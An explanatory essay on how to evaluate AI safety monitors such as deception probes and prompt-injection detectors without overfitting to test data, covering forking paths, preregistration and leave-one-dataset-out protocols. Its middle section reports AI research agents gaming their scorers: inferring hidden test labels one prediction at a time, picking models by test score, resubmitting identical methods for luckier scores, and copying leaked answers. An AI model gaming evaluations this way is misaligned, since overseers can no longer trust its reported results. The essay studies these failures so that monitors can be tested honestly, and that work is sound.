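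Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the same puzzle. Statistical tradition held that test sets should be kept locked away. Machine learning researchers shared them freely, and benchmarks worked even though, by that standard, they should not have. According to a summary of the preface on the news site daily.dev, the book's central argument is that the useful scientific product of a benchmark is the ranking of models, and the absolute scores matter much less.

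The image results support this view, since the rankings stayed stable while the accuracies fell by up to 15 points. But a deployer can't tell from stable rankings how many attacks a monitor will miss.

### Agents that query a test set thousands of times

The explanations based on human habits become less convincing when AI agents do the research. An agent can work day and night, proposing a method, scoring it and using the result to design the next one. In one search for misuse probes, Kramár and colleagues evaluated about 2,500 designs, more than the 200 teams in the photo-quality competition submitted in total.

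Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best programs found so far. The system started from a probe with attention pooling and searched for designs with a lower weighted error on validation data. They then retrained the final design and compared it with the original on the test data.

| Measure | Type of data included in the search | Original probe | AlphaEvolve's probe |
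|---|---|---|---|
| Overall weighted error | Partly | 3.53% | 2.53% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | Yes | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | Yes | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Missed attacks that a language model had disguised | No | 43.4% | 27.6% |

The search had found a good solution to the particular weakness that its feedback measured. Much of the improvement came from long prompts, which the original probe handled very badly. Results improved on one of the two kinds of attack absent from the search and worsened on the other. On nine public datasets with a different language model, the new design had no advantage, with a median AUROC of 0.9833 against 0.9834 for the original type of probe.

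Kramár and colleagues report that the test results improved less than they had expected from the validation results. They attribute a large early drop in validation error to luck, because some random starting points happened to suit the metric, and they reduced this effect by training each design from several starting points. The long-prompt result may be slightly too favourable because the search used some long-prompt data that the main experiments reserved for evaluation, though they think any contamination was minor.

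An agent can also exploit the scoring system in ways a human researcher probably wouldn't. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 the task of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on true labels. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 within five days.

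The agents could not see the test labels but could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Some worked out the true labels of the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Others trained many copies of a model from different starting points, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set "a validation set". A Ladder with a margin larger than the effect of one example would have stopped single-prediction changes from revealing labels. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser, more practical limits the agents planned their submissions more carefully.

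The agents' methods had mixed results on unseen data. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences to mathematics and coding, with some retuning of hyperparameters. The best method worked on both, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried another of the agents' leading methods on a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

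Testing on a somewhat different dataset did not reliably expose the agents' shortcuts either. In mathematics, for instance, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. Shortcuts like this also worked on the test data that Wen and colleagues had chosen to be out of distribution.

Results were better when agents were scored on several datasets at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents received scores on three to five benchmarks but never saw the test examples. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if performance on any benchmark fails to improve. A further benchmark was kept hidden from the agents.

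For all ten behaviours, the method that topped the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Some of each gain survived, but the result does not show how much, and beating an untrained model is a low bar. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not generalise. A builder who lets an agent tune a monitor therefore has good reason to score it on several dissimilar datasets. Relying on a single shared test set, as many safety papers do, is the riskiest arrangement.

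Chen and colleagues note that the winning scores are still biased upwards, since each is the best of roughly 150. Some agents deliberately tried to increase that bias. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues excluded all 39 from their reported results.

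They compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark to choose which to test further, which turned the benchmark into validation data. They therefore based their final assessment on simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. The selected methods reduced the bad behaviour in those conversations in almost every case.

A smaller study shows that a good score on the tuning data is a poor guide to performance on new tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tested GEPA, a program that automatically improves an AI agent's set-up, first on one group of tasks and then with new tasks added. GEPA made strong gains in the first phase, but they carried over only weakly to the new tasks or even made performance on them worse.

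In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the evaluation program accidentally printed the correct answers, and the coding agent Codex wrote some of them directly into its solution. The researchers predicted that this solution would fail on unseen data, but the algorithm underneath the copied answers transferred better than those of the other solutions.

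## Choices that depend on the data but are never reported

Chen and colleagues could tell how many methods their agents had tried because the agents submitted each one for scoring. Human researchers rarely keep such a record. Even a complete record would miss part of the problem, because test data can also affect a result through choices that researchers make without running another test.

### One analysis, many possible ones

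*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) made this argument about psychology, where researchers usually support a finding with a p-value, the probability of seeing a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 5%. The result of a test is a function T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is all the choices behind the analysis, such as which cases to exclude. Researchers who preregister a study fix φ before seeing y, while those who are fishing try many versions of φ and report the best. Gelman and Loken were concerned with researchers who run only one test, T(y; φ(y)), but would have run a different one if the data had been different.

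Gelman and Loken's main example is a study which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers had combined the two colours, but a pattern in pink alone would also have fitted their theory. They counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility and compared them with all other days. Another paper in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers weren't trying different analyses until one gave a significant result. The researchers saw one dataset, and each choice seemed to follow from their theory and that data. But a p-value describes what would happen across all the datasets that chance could have produced, so it is wrong if other data would have led to another analysis.

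The criticism depends on what researchers would have done if the data had been different, and they can deny that they would have changed their analysis. Gelman and Loken answer that anyone who had fixed the analysis beforehand could have registered it. They conclude only that the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, not that the findings are false.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured how much the freedom to choose among analyses can matter. They simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

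| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten people per group after a first look | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment, in which students who heard the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" turned out to be nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). Every statement in the short report was true, but it left out a third song, about a dozen other questions, and the researchers' checks of the results after roughly every ten participants. The p-value was 0.33 without an adjustment for the age of each student's father.

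### Forks in testing a monitor

Someone who tests a monitor faces similar choices:

- **Which datasets count as deception.** Role-play can be in, because the model says false things, or out, because it is only playing along.
- **Which responses to filter out.** Candidates include refusals, very short replies and cases with disputed labels.
- **Which tokens to pool.** The probe can average the whole reply or only the final answer.
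- **Which prompt the baseline gets.** A probe looks better beside a judge with a poor prompt.
- **Which metric leads.** A probe can come first by AUROC and last at low false positive rates, as that of Alfano and colleagues did.
- **When debugging stops.** An AUROC of 0.55 makes a researcher look for a bug, and one of 0.85 usually does not, so the bugs that survive tend to be those that raise the score.

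Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on role-play and tests it on 50 deceptive and 50 honest replies from a simulated sales agent. A trial run gives an AUROC of 0.67. The researcher then tries three changes in turn and keeps each one because it raises the score.

| Change | AUROC | Reason for it | Reason available had the score fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out replies under ten words | 0.69 | They are too short to judge | A deployed monitor sees short replies too |
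| Pool only the final answer | 0.72 | The lie is in the answer | The model plans the lie in its reasoning |
| Count misleading half-truths as deceptive | 0.74 | They create a false belief | The training data had only outright lies |

The researcher then freezes the code, runs the final test once and reports 0.74. The researcher can truthfully write in the paper that the final evaluation ran once.

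Luck could produce much of this rise even if none of the changes made a real difference. With a true AUROC of 0.70, the standard error on 100 replies is about 0.052. If the two versions in each comparison share 75% of their error variance, the formula for the best of two candidates gives an average excess of 0.015 per choice, or about 0.044 over three choices if their effects are independent. Any real improvement would come from knowledge of the target data.

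### Why counting tests does not help

Statisticians often correct for multiple tests by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Simmons and colleagues rejected this remedy because nobody can tell which choices, or how many, contributed to a given finding. In their simulation, the four choices allowed 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses. Four independent tests would produce at least one false positive 18.5% of the time, and 72 would do so 97.5% of the time. The simulated rate of 60.7% corresponds to about 18 independent tests, a number nobody could have guessed from a description of the study.

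The researcher with the sales-agent data could also have avoided the intermediate scores. They could have read the replies that the probe ranked wrongly and thought of all three changes at once, and then the only runs to count would have been the trial run and the final test. The formal results on adaptive reuse cover such cases, but their guarantees are useless with only a hundred examples.

Reviewers are unlikely to spot the problem in a finished paper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a 2026 study from Stanford, AI agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data and often reached opposing conclusions. Yet 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by other AI systems, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. Coding assistants make it faster to try many analyses, but harder to reconstruct which ones were tried. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis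 Contract* (2026) points out that these assistants keep no record of earlier attempts unless the analyst sets one up.

### Measured flexibility in language-model research

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far such choices can change conclusions when a language model labels the data. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. With the best models, a reasonable configuration picked at random led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses. Someone free to pick the configuration after seeing the results could produce a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

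The 94.4% measures what researchers could do through selection, not how often they do it. In most of the errors behind the 31%, the labels failed to reveal a real effect. Builders who use a language model to label a monitor's test data must also choose a model and prompt, and they can do so after seeing which labels favour their monitor.

Results from experiments on the models themselves are also unstable. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull later estimates towards it. The versions differed in model, system prompt, question and treatment of outliers, among other things, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models whose results agreed and presented that agreement as a robustness check.

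Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied safety scores using 60,112 responses from six models. Replacing the language-model judge with a keyword rule for spotting refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also read the raw responses and found a text-matching bug that had produced a false gap of 48 percentage points on one test. A researcher who stopped debugging once the results looked plausible might have published that gap.

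### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also test many versions of a product and make only one score public. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each language model's rating. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many unreleased models there. Meta tested 27 in a single month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

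To test how much a second attempt can raise a score, they submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena first replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that a company can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release. In a longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that the two scores for the identical model had overlapping confidence intervals. It also rejected the paper's simulated gain, which depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The paper reports this gain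 inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

That estimate is plausible. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a score based on 3,000 votes against equal opponents has a standard error of about 6 points. With 50 identical models, the highest score would be about 14 points too high by chance. The overlapping intervals are a weaker defence, because picking the highest of many scores favours those that this kind of noise has raised.

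LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. If more than ten models had been tested in parallel, it planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. New votes remove the effect of luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena users like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, while Singh and colleagues see a risk of overfitting to the Arena. A safety benchmark with a fixed set of labelled examples gets no new votes, so the effect of luck stays in the score too.

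### Disclosing the search and showing every result

Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors list every variable and condition and report results with and without any exclusions. For a monitor, this means naming every dataset and configuration scored on the target and giving the score before filtering. Von Klinski and colleagues did something similar when they disclosed their exception on layers. Disclosure relies on memory and honesty, but it turns an omission into a false statement, which is riskier for the author. Vaccaro points out that publishing the code is no substitute, because the code reproduces only the final version.

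A multiverse analysis goes further by running the alternatives. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) describes four steps:

1. List every decision that could have gone another way.
2. Find the legitimate alternatives for each.
3. Remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for all the rest.

The three choices in the sales-agent example give eight combinations. If readers could see that the eight AUROCs ran from 0.65 to 0.74, with a median of 0.69, they would know that the paper had reported the highest.

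Gringras ran multiverse analyses of different ways of deploying a model. Having a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer lowered measured safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the 384 specifications in an exploratory multiverse. By contrast, splitting each task among several workers significantly lowered measured safety in all 18 specifications of the main multiverse.

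Someone still has to decide which alternatives are legitimate, and that decision can depend on the results too. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large number of poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. Lists of choices may also omit most of what affects the results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study in which many teams analysed the same data, and the differences its organisers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained. A deployer also can't tell what performance to expect from the spread of scores, since they will use one configuration and not the median of eight.

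### Registering a plan

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on language models in which researchers state the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the rules for excluding responses, and the number of prompts and models they tried beforehand. A researcher who plans to test several models must name and report all of them. The template includes earlier trials because a researcher could otherwise try many prompts and models, register the combination that worked best and present its result as a prediction.

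Gringras writes that preregistration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and Gringras's own study shows how hard it is to follow a registered plan. The items registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to be factual questions about the models themselves, so Gringras added a different set. Gringras also added a sixth model to the five in the plan and replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one. A second experiment was supposed to use new questions but reused 600 from the first. Readers can judge each change because the plans were public and the paper lists the changes, but without a registration they would not have known that anything had changed.

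Preregistration does little when researchers already know the data. Gelman and Loken call it "close to meaningless" for public datasets that they and others have analysed many times. The same applies to a deception dataset if everybody in the field has seen its examples and published scores.

### Exploring first, then confirming

A more basic objection is that preregistration suits engineering badly, because building a monitor is mostly trial and error and nobody can say which layer or pooling rule will work before trying some. Gelman and Loken have the same reservation about preregistering their own research, since their most important hypotheses came from looking at the data. Vaccaro quotes economists who see no benefit in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, but replies that cheap experiments make undisclosed searching easier.

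The objection is valid for registering the search, but the builder can search freely and register only a final test on new data. Gelman and Loken describe a psychology project by Nosek, Spies and Motyl that worked this way. Their first experiment, on perception and political attitudes, found a large, significant effect. Before publishing, they repeated it on a large new sample with a fixed analysis. The repeat should have had a 99% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but it found no significant effect (p = 0.59).

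An experiment from September 2026 used the same approach to study pooling in deception probes. It followed up the replication on five small models, in which probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging below honest effort. The researcher suspected that averaging over the whole response had made the probes sensitive to the response's format. After exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the researcher decided to compare pooling over the whole response with pooling over only its last four tokens. The researcher then froze the protocol, including the one quantity that would count as the main result, and ran it on Llama-3.2-3B, a model not used in the exploratory work.

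The test used 912 responses, each in its original form and as a fixed sentence that gave only the selected answer.

| Tokens pooled | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The main result was the difference between the two changes, 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The researcher chose this quantity and the four-token window beforehand, so picking the most striking comparison cannot explain the result. Someone who tried both pooling rules on the original responses (the first column) but mentioned only the second would have reported 0.577 instead of 0.221.

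The confirmation was narrower than a test on new data. It used existing sandbagging responses, and its model, Llama-3.2-3B, had already appeared in the earlier replication. Llama-3.2-3B also belongs to the same family as one of the two models used for exploration. On the other exploration model, Gemma-2-9B, the fixed sentence had hardly changed the score under whole-response pooling.

After the main analysis, the researcher found that the code had split some training responses incorrectly. Correcting this changed the difference from 0.400 to 0.395. The researcher kept the frozen result as the main result and reported the corrected figure as a separate check, so the main result was not chosen again after the bug was found.

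## How to run an honest held-out evaluation of a monitor

A fixed plan protects a final test only if the test data are also new to the monitor and its builder. The protocol below uses both a fixed plan and new data. It is for builders who train a monitor on source data and want to know how well it will work elsewhere.

1. State what the deployer will know. Write down which labels from the target setting, if any, the deployer will have when choosing the settings. Otherwise an evaluator can use labels that no deployer will have and still present the score as a forecast of deployment.
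2. Divide the data by dataset, scenario and underlying fact, never by row. Keep the honest and deceptive versions of one statement on the same side, along with any paraphrases. Otherwise the monitor can do well on a test case because it trained on a near copy.
3. Keep whole target datasets for the test. Otherwise the monitor can score well by recognising a dataset's format, which new conversations will not share.
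4. Choose every setting on source data or on separate development datasets. This includes the sign of the score, the prompt and the rule for breaking ties. It keeps both luck and knowledge of the target out of the result.
5. Set the threshold on independent harmless cases that played no part in training. A threshold read off the test curve gives a false positive rate that the deployer may not get.
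6. Lock the configuration and record it. Save the code, the weights, the threshold, the list of test cases and the result that would count as success. Otherwise a small repair after a first look at the scores can become another round of tuning.
7. Test once. A test set that guides a second version of the monitor has become validation data.
8. Report failures. Include crashed runs, excluded cases and datasets on which the monitor did badly. Otherwise the average covers only the cases that went well.

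### Why random rows are not enough

Li and colleagues ran into the problem that step 2 addresses. They originally split the data for one experiment by row, but some requests occurred in several rows and ended up in both training and testing. The prompts also contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. In a later study, they corrected the numbering, kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split, used a fixed layer and chose the regularisation within the training data. Their new probes predicted from the prompt alone whether a model's reply would be unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 for three other models, so a careful split can still produce a high score. Because the probes and labels also changed, these results don't show how much the repeated requests had inflated the earlier ones.

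*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) compares the two kinds of split directly. The monitors had to predict whether an AI agent that had read an attacker's hidden instruction would obey it. Many of the 240 cases shared a user task, such as handling a particular email.

| Monitor | AUROC, cases split individually | AUROC, tasks kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| Text classifier using weighted word counts | 0.855 | 0.780 |
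| Simpler text classifier (naive Bayes) | 0.793 | 0.673 |

All three monitors had apparently learned something about which tasks tend to go wrong, and this did not help with new tasks. The simplest classifier's performance fell twice as much as the probe's, so a careless split can also distort a comparison between monitors.

Overlap sometimes matters less than this. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a dataset about refusals also occurred in its official training set. Leaving them out lowered the best monitor's detection rate by only about one percentage point at the threshold for 5% false positives. But evaluators can know this only if they look for the overlap and measure its effect. Exact matching misses paraphrases and lightly edited copies. In *Gate AI*, a preprint about their own detector of prompt attacks, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) add a check that groups prompts whose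 sets of five-character sequences overlap by at least 80%.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a builder with several datasets trains the monitor on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats until every dataset has been the test set. Fomin did this with 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, to evaluate linear probes that detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Two were so similar that Fomin merged them, which left 17 rounds.

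| Model whose activations the probe reads | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(A point here is 0.01 of AUROC. The rounded scores for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9.)

The gap comes mainly from training on the target's datasets rather than from tuning. Both Llama scores use the same layer, token position and type of classifier. The main difference is whether the training data included other prompts from the test dataset. For the other models, Fomin chose the layer and position by held-out accuracy, which would tend to raise the held-out score and narrow the gap. A builder who fixed every setting in advance would still have reported 0.996 after ordinary cross-validation.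 The datasets' official test splits did not help either, as the Llama probe scored 0.997 on them.

Cross-validation inflated the scores so much because a classifier could get many labels right by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, and a second classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time.

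The held-out AUROC pools scores from 17 different probes, so it can fall if one probe gives generally higher scores than another, even when each ranks its own dataset well. However, accuracy on five datasets with both kinds of prompt also fell, by 12.5 percentage points on average, so pooling and single-label datasets do not fully explain the drop.

Accuracy also varied widely across datasets and models, which the average doesn't show. The Llama probe correctly classified 99.6% of one held-out dataset of harmless instructions but only 42.8% of the requests in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, where attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of attacks, while the probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none.

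Holding out a dataset can still give an inflated score if a similar dataset stays in training. Fomin's accuracy on direct harmful requests fell from 71.1% when holding out single datasets to 44.6% when holding out whole categories of attack, because the two datasets in that category resemble each other. Holding out one dataset also leaves any copies of its prompts in the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. A builder should therefore search for duplicates before making the split, and hold out a whole category if deployers are likely to face new kinds of attack.

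Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation can also be too strict. A company that will train its monitor on labelled conversations from its own service wants to know how the monitor performs on new conversations from that service. Cross-validation that keeps related conversations in the same fold estimates this. As Fomin points out, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation doesn't measure how a monitor would perform against attackers who adapt to it.

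### How selection gets back in

Suppose a builder runs a leave-one-dataset-out evaluation for each of seven configurations and reports the one with the highest average. No probe was trained on its test dataset, but the builder used the results on every test dataset to choose the configuration. The average is therefore an oracle score, although a milder one than the builder would get by picking the best configuration separately for each dataset.

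Fomin reports held-out accuracies for seven combinations of layer and token position on Llama, enough to compare several ways of choosing a combination. The averages below weight all 17 datasets equally.

| How the combination is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed: last layer, end of the user's message | 80.6% |
| Best average over all 17 datasets | 81.4% |
| Best average over the other 16 datasets | 78.2% |
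| Best for each dataset separately | 85.8% |

The entire difference between 81.4% and 78.2% comes from LLMail, a dataset of attacks hidden in emails. With LLMail included, layer 27 at the end of the user's message has the best average, and it catches 84.0% of the LLMail attacks. A builder who had never seen LLMail would have picked the last layer at the very end of the prompt, which has the best average on the other datasets but catches only 29.1% of the LLMail attacks. (One other dataset produces an exact tie, settled here in favour of layer 27.) The fixed combination did better than this search, though with only 17 datasets that may be chance.

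The 78.2% is still only an approximation, because the scores used to choose a combination for LLMail came from probes that had LLMail in their training data. The complete procedure applies nested cross-validation to whole datasets:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. For each configuration, hold out each of the other 16 datasets in turn, train on the remaining 15, and average the 16 scores.
3. Train the configuration with the best average on all 16 datasets, and score it on the one set aside.
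4. Repeat for every dataset, and average the 17 results.

For seven configurations, this takes 969 training runs, compared with 119 for the simple version. (A probe trained without datasets A and B can be used both when A is set aside and when B is, which halves the number of training runs in step 2.) This is practical for a linear probe, which trains in minutes. It is impractical for a guard classifier that takes a day to train, so the builder has to fix most settings beforehand. Sinha fixed the layer without a search when moving from a model with 28 layers to two models with 32. The original probe read layer 20, so the new ones read layer 23, which is at the same relative depth.

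### Locking the monitor and testing it once

Gao turned steps 5 to 8 into a formal procedure. Before the test, Gao writes down what the monitor should predict, when it reads the model, what information a competing monitor may use, and what counts as one case. Gao splits the data so that no case appears in more than one part, then trains the monitors, freezes them, and sets the thresholds on separate harmless cases. Digital fingerprints of the files show whether they were changed later. The test runs once, on a fixed list of cases, and failed runs stay in the record.

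If there are too few calibration data to set a threshold at the required confidence, the monitor abstains, as it did on the web-browsing dataset. The report must record this as an abstention, not as a false positive rate of zero.

Gao also distinguishes three claims that a result might support, each of which needs everything required for the one above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Representation accessibility: the activations carry information about the behaviour | A frozen probe ranks held-out cases well |
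| Restricted predictive value: the activations improve on a given monitor that reads only visible information | A gain over that monitor at the same moment, with a confidence interval above zero |
| Alarm-policy validity: the monitor works as an alarm | A locked threshold, false positives within the limit, enough test cases, and a detection rate above a minimum set beforehand |

None of Gao's four settings supported a claim of alarm-policy validity. The monitors for high-stakes conversations and for refusals reached restricted predictive value. Both combined activations with visible text and clearly beat text alone at the 5% threshold, but at that threshold they caught 64.2% and 71.9% of positive cases, below the 80% minimum. Gao had also seen earlier results on both datasets and had not fixed the required number of test cases in advance.

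The monitors for AgentDojo and web browsing reached only representation accessibility. On AgentDojo, the text monitor caught two of 38 harmful cases at the 5% threshold, and the combined monitor caught one. At the 10% threshold, both caught the same 22 cases. On the web-browsing data, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.02, but the interval included zero.

The AgentDojo test shows how these rules apply in practice. Gao ran the planned test even though cross-validation on the training data had already suggested that activations would not help. Of 1,190 planned attempts, 25 did not finish, and Gao did not replace them. The test ended two harmful cases short of the 40 required. Gao labelled it as having insufficient support and did not generate more cases, although doing so would have been easy. Simmons and colleagues showed that deciding whether to add data after seeing the results can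 produce false positives.

The procedure rejected all four monitors, so it has not yet been shown to accept a good one. Gao acknowledges that the studies only demonstrate the rejection of unsupported claims. The 80% minimum was also chosen for this project, and a deployer who would otherwise have no monitor might be glad to catch 64% of dangerous conversations at a low false positive rate. The three claims are useful for that deployer too, because they separate the reasons for rejection. Collecting more calibration cases can fix a shortage of them, while a probe that adds nothing beyond the text may need a different design.

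### What the protocol costs

The number of datasets limits precision more than the number of prompts does. The accuracy of Fomin's fixed combination varies across the 17 held-out datasets with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If a deployer's data are like another draw from the same pool of datasets, the standard error of the 80.6% average is 16/√17, or about 4 points, which gives a margin of roughly 8 points either way despite the 105,000 prompts. A deception researcher with four datasets and the same variation would have a margin about three times as wide, and should report each dataset separately rather than rely on the average.

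Holding out whole datasets also leaves less data for training. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of deception, a monitor tested on it never trains on that kind. The score then measures how well the monitor detects an unfamiliar kind of deception, which is harder than the task it would face if the deployer could train on that dataset. Collecting a second dataset of the same kind from different people is expensive, but it provides data for both training and testing.

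A builder can also run out of test data. Once they have studied the errors on a test set, it is still good development data, but any improved version of the monitor needs a new test set. A builder with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases could divide them into ten batches and open one for each major version. However, an AUROC from one batch would have about three times the standard error of one from the whole collection, so two or three larger batches are usually a better compromise. An algorithm such as Thresholdout can allow more evaluations on the same test set, but its formal guarantee needs far more data than most safety researchers have.

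For a small project, the full protocol may take more work than the monitor justifies. A builder who only wants to know whether an idea is promising can use ordinary cross-validation, provided the write-up calls the result exploratory. Li and colleagues call their comparison between probes and the best guards exploratory.

### What to report

The main result should be the score of the configuration chosen from source data. The report should also state how many configurations the builder tried, including those from abandoned experiments, and how many target labels influenced any choice. The oracle score is worth including if it is labeled as a ceiling. So is the spread of scores across configurations, because readers can use it to judge whether the choice mattered.

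Suppose a builder tries 96 configurations of a deception probe, one for each combination of 32 layers and three pooling rules. The builder chooses one by leaving out each of five source datasets in turn, then sets its threshold to allow at most 5% false positives on 300 independent harmless cases from a development dataset. The invented results below come from three test datasets that the builder did not use to choose the configuration or the threshold.

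| Test dataset | Deceptive + honest cases | AUROC (95% interval) | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | 150 + 150 | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 4% | 26% |
| Role-play | 200 + 200 | 0.71 (0.66–0.76) | 12% | 35% |
| Sandbagging | 100 + 100 | 0.55 (0.47–0.63) | 3% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.68 | 6% | 22% |

After recording these results, the builder scores the other 95 configurations on the same data.

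| Test dataset | Source-only choice | Middle half of the 96 | Best single configuration for all three | Best for each dataset (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent | 0.78 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Role-play | 0.71 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Sandbagging | 0.55 | 0.46–0.58 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.68 | | 0.73 | 0.80 |

A paper that gave only the ceiling would report an AUROC of 0.80, and readers would probably expect a useful monitor. But the monitor in the first table misses almost four in five deceptive replies and is close to guessing on sandbagging. Using the target labels to choose one configuration accounts for 0.05 of the 0.12 difference, and letting the choice vary between datasets accounts for the other 0.07. Both parts include some luck. The spread also shows that choosing on source data beat most configurations on the sales data but gave an ordinary result on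 the other two datasets.

The order of the two tables matters because scoring all 96 configurations is harmless only after the main result is recorded. Once they have been scored, the test data can't fairly test any later choice.

Using a single threshold also showed that it didn't transfer to role-play, where it produced 12% false positives, more than twice the intended rate. A separate threshold for each dataset would have kept all three rates close to 5% and hidden this failure.

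Goehausen and Sousa follow this rule in their evaluation on 16 public benchmarks. They apply one threshold to every benchmark and report how far it would have to move on each one to give the same false positive rate. But when they compare against competitors, they adjust the threshold on each benchmark to match the competitor's published false positive rate. They acknowledge that this uses the test rows twice and slightly inflates their score.

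Their main result should still be interpreted cautiously. They write in one place that they chose the common threshold on separate validation data, and in another that they searched for it on the predictions being scored. More importantly, the main F1 score comes from cross-validation in which all 16 benchmarks contribute training data. The thresholds chosen in the five folds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. On familiar data, attacks and harmless prompts apparently scored so far apart that almost any threshold worked. Such data are therefore little help in choosing a threshold for an unfamiliar source.

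### Tests run by somebody else

Builders who follow every step can still know too much about a public test set from reading other papers that used it. A separate party can prevent this by keeping the test cases secret, running the monitor on them and returning only a score.

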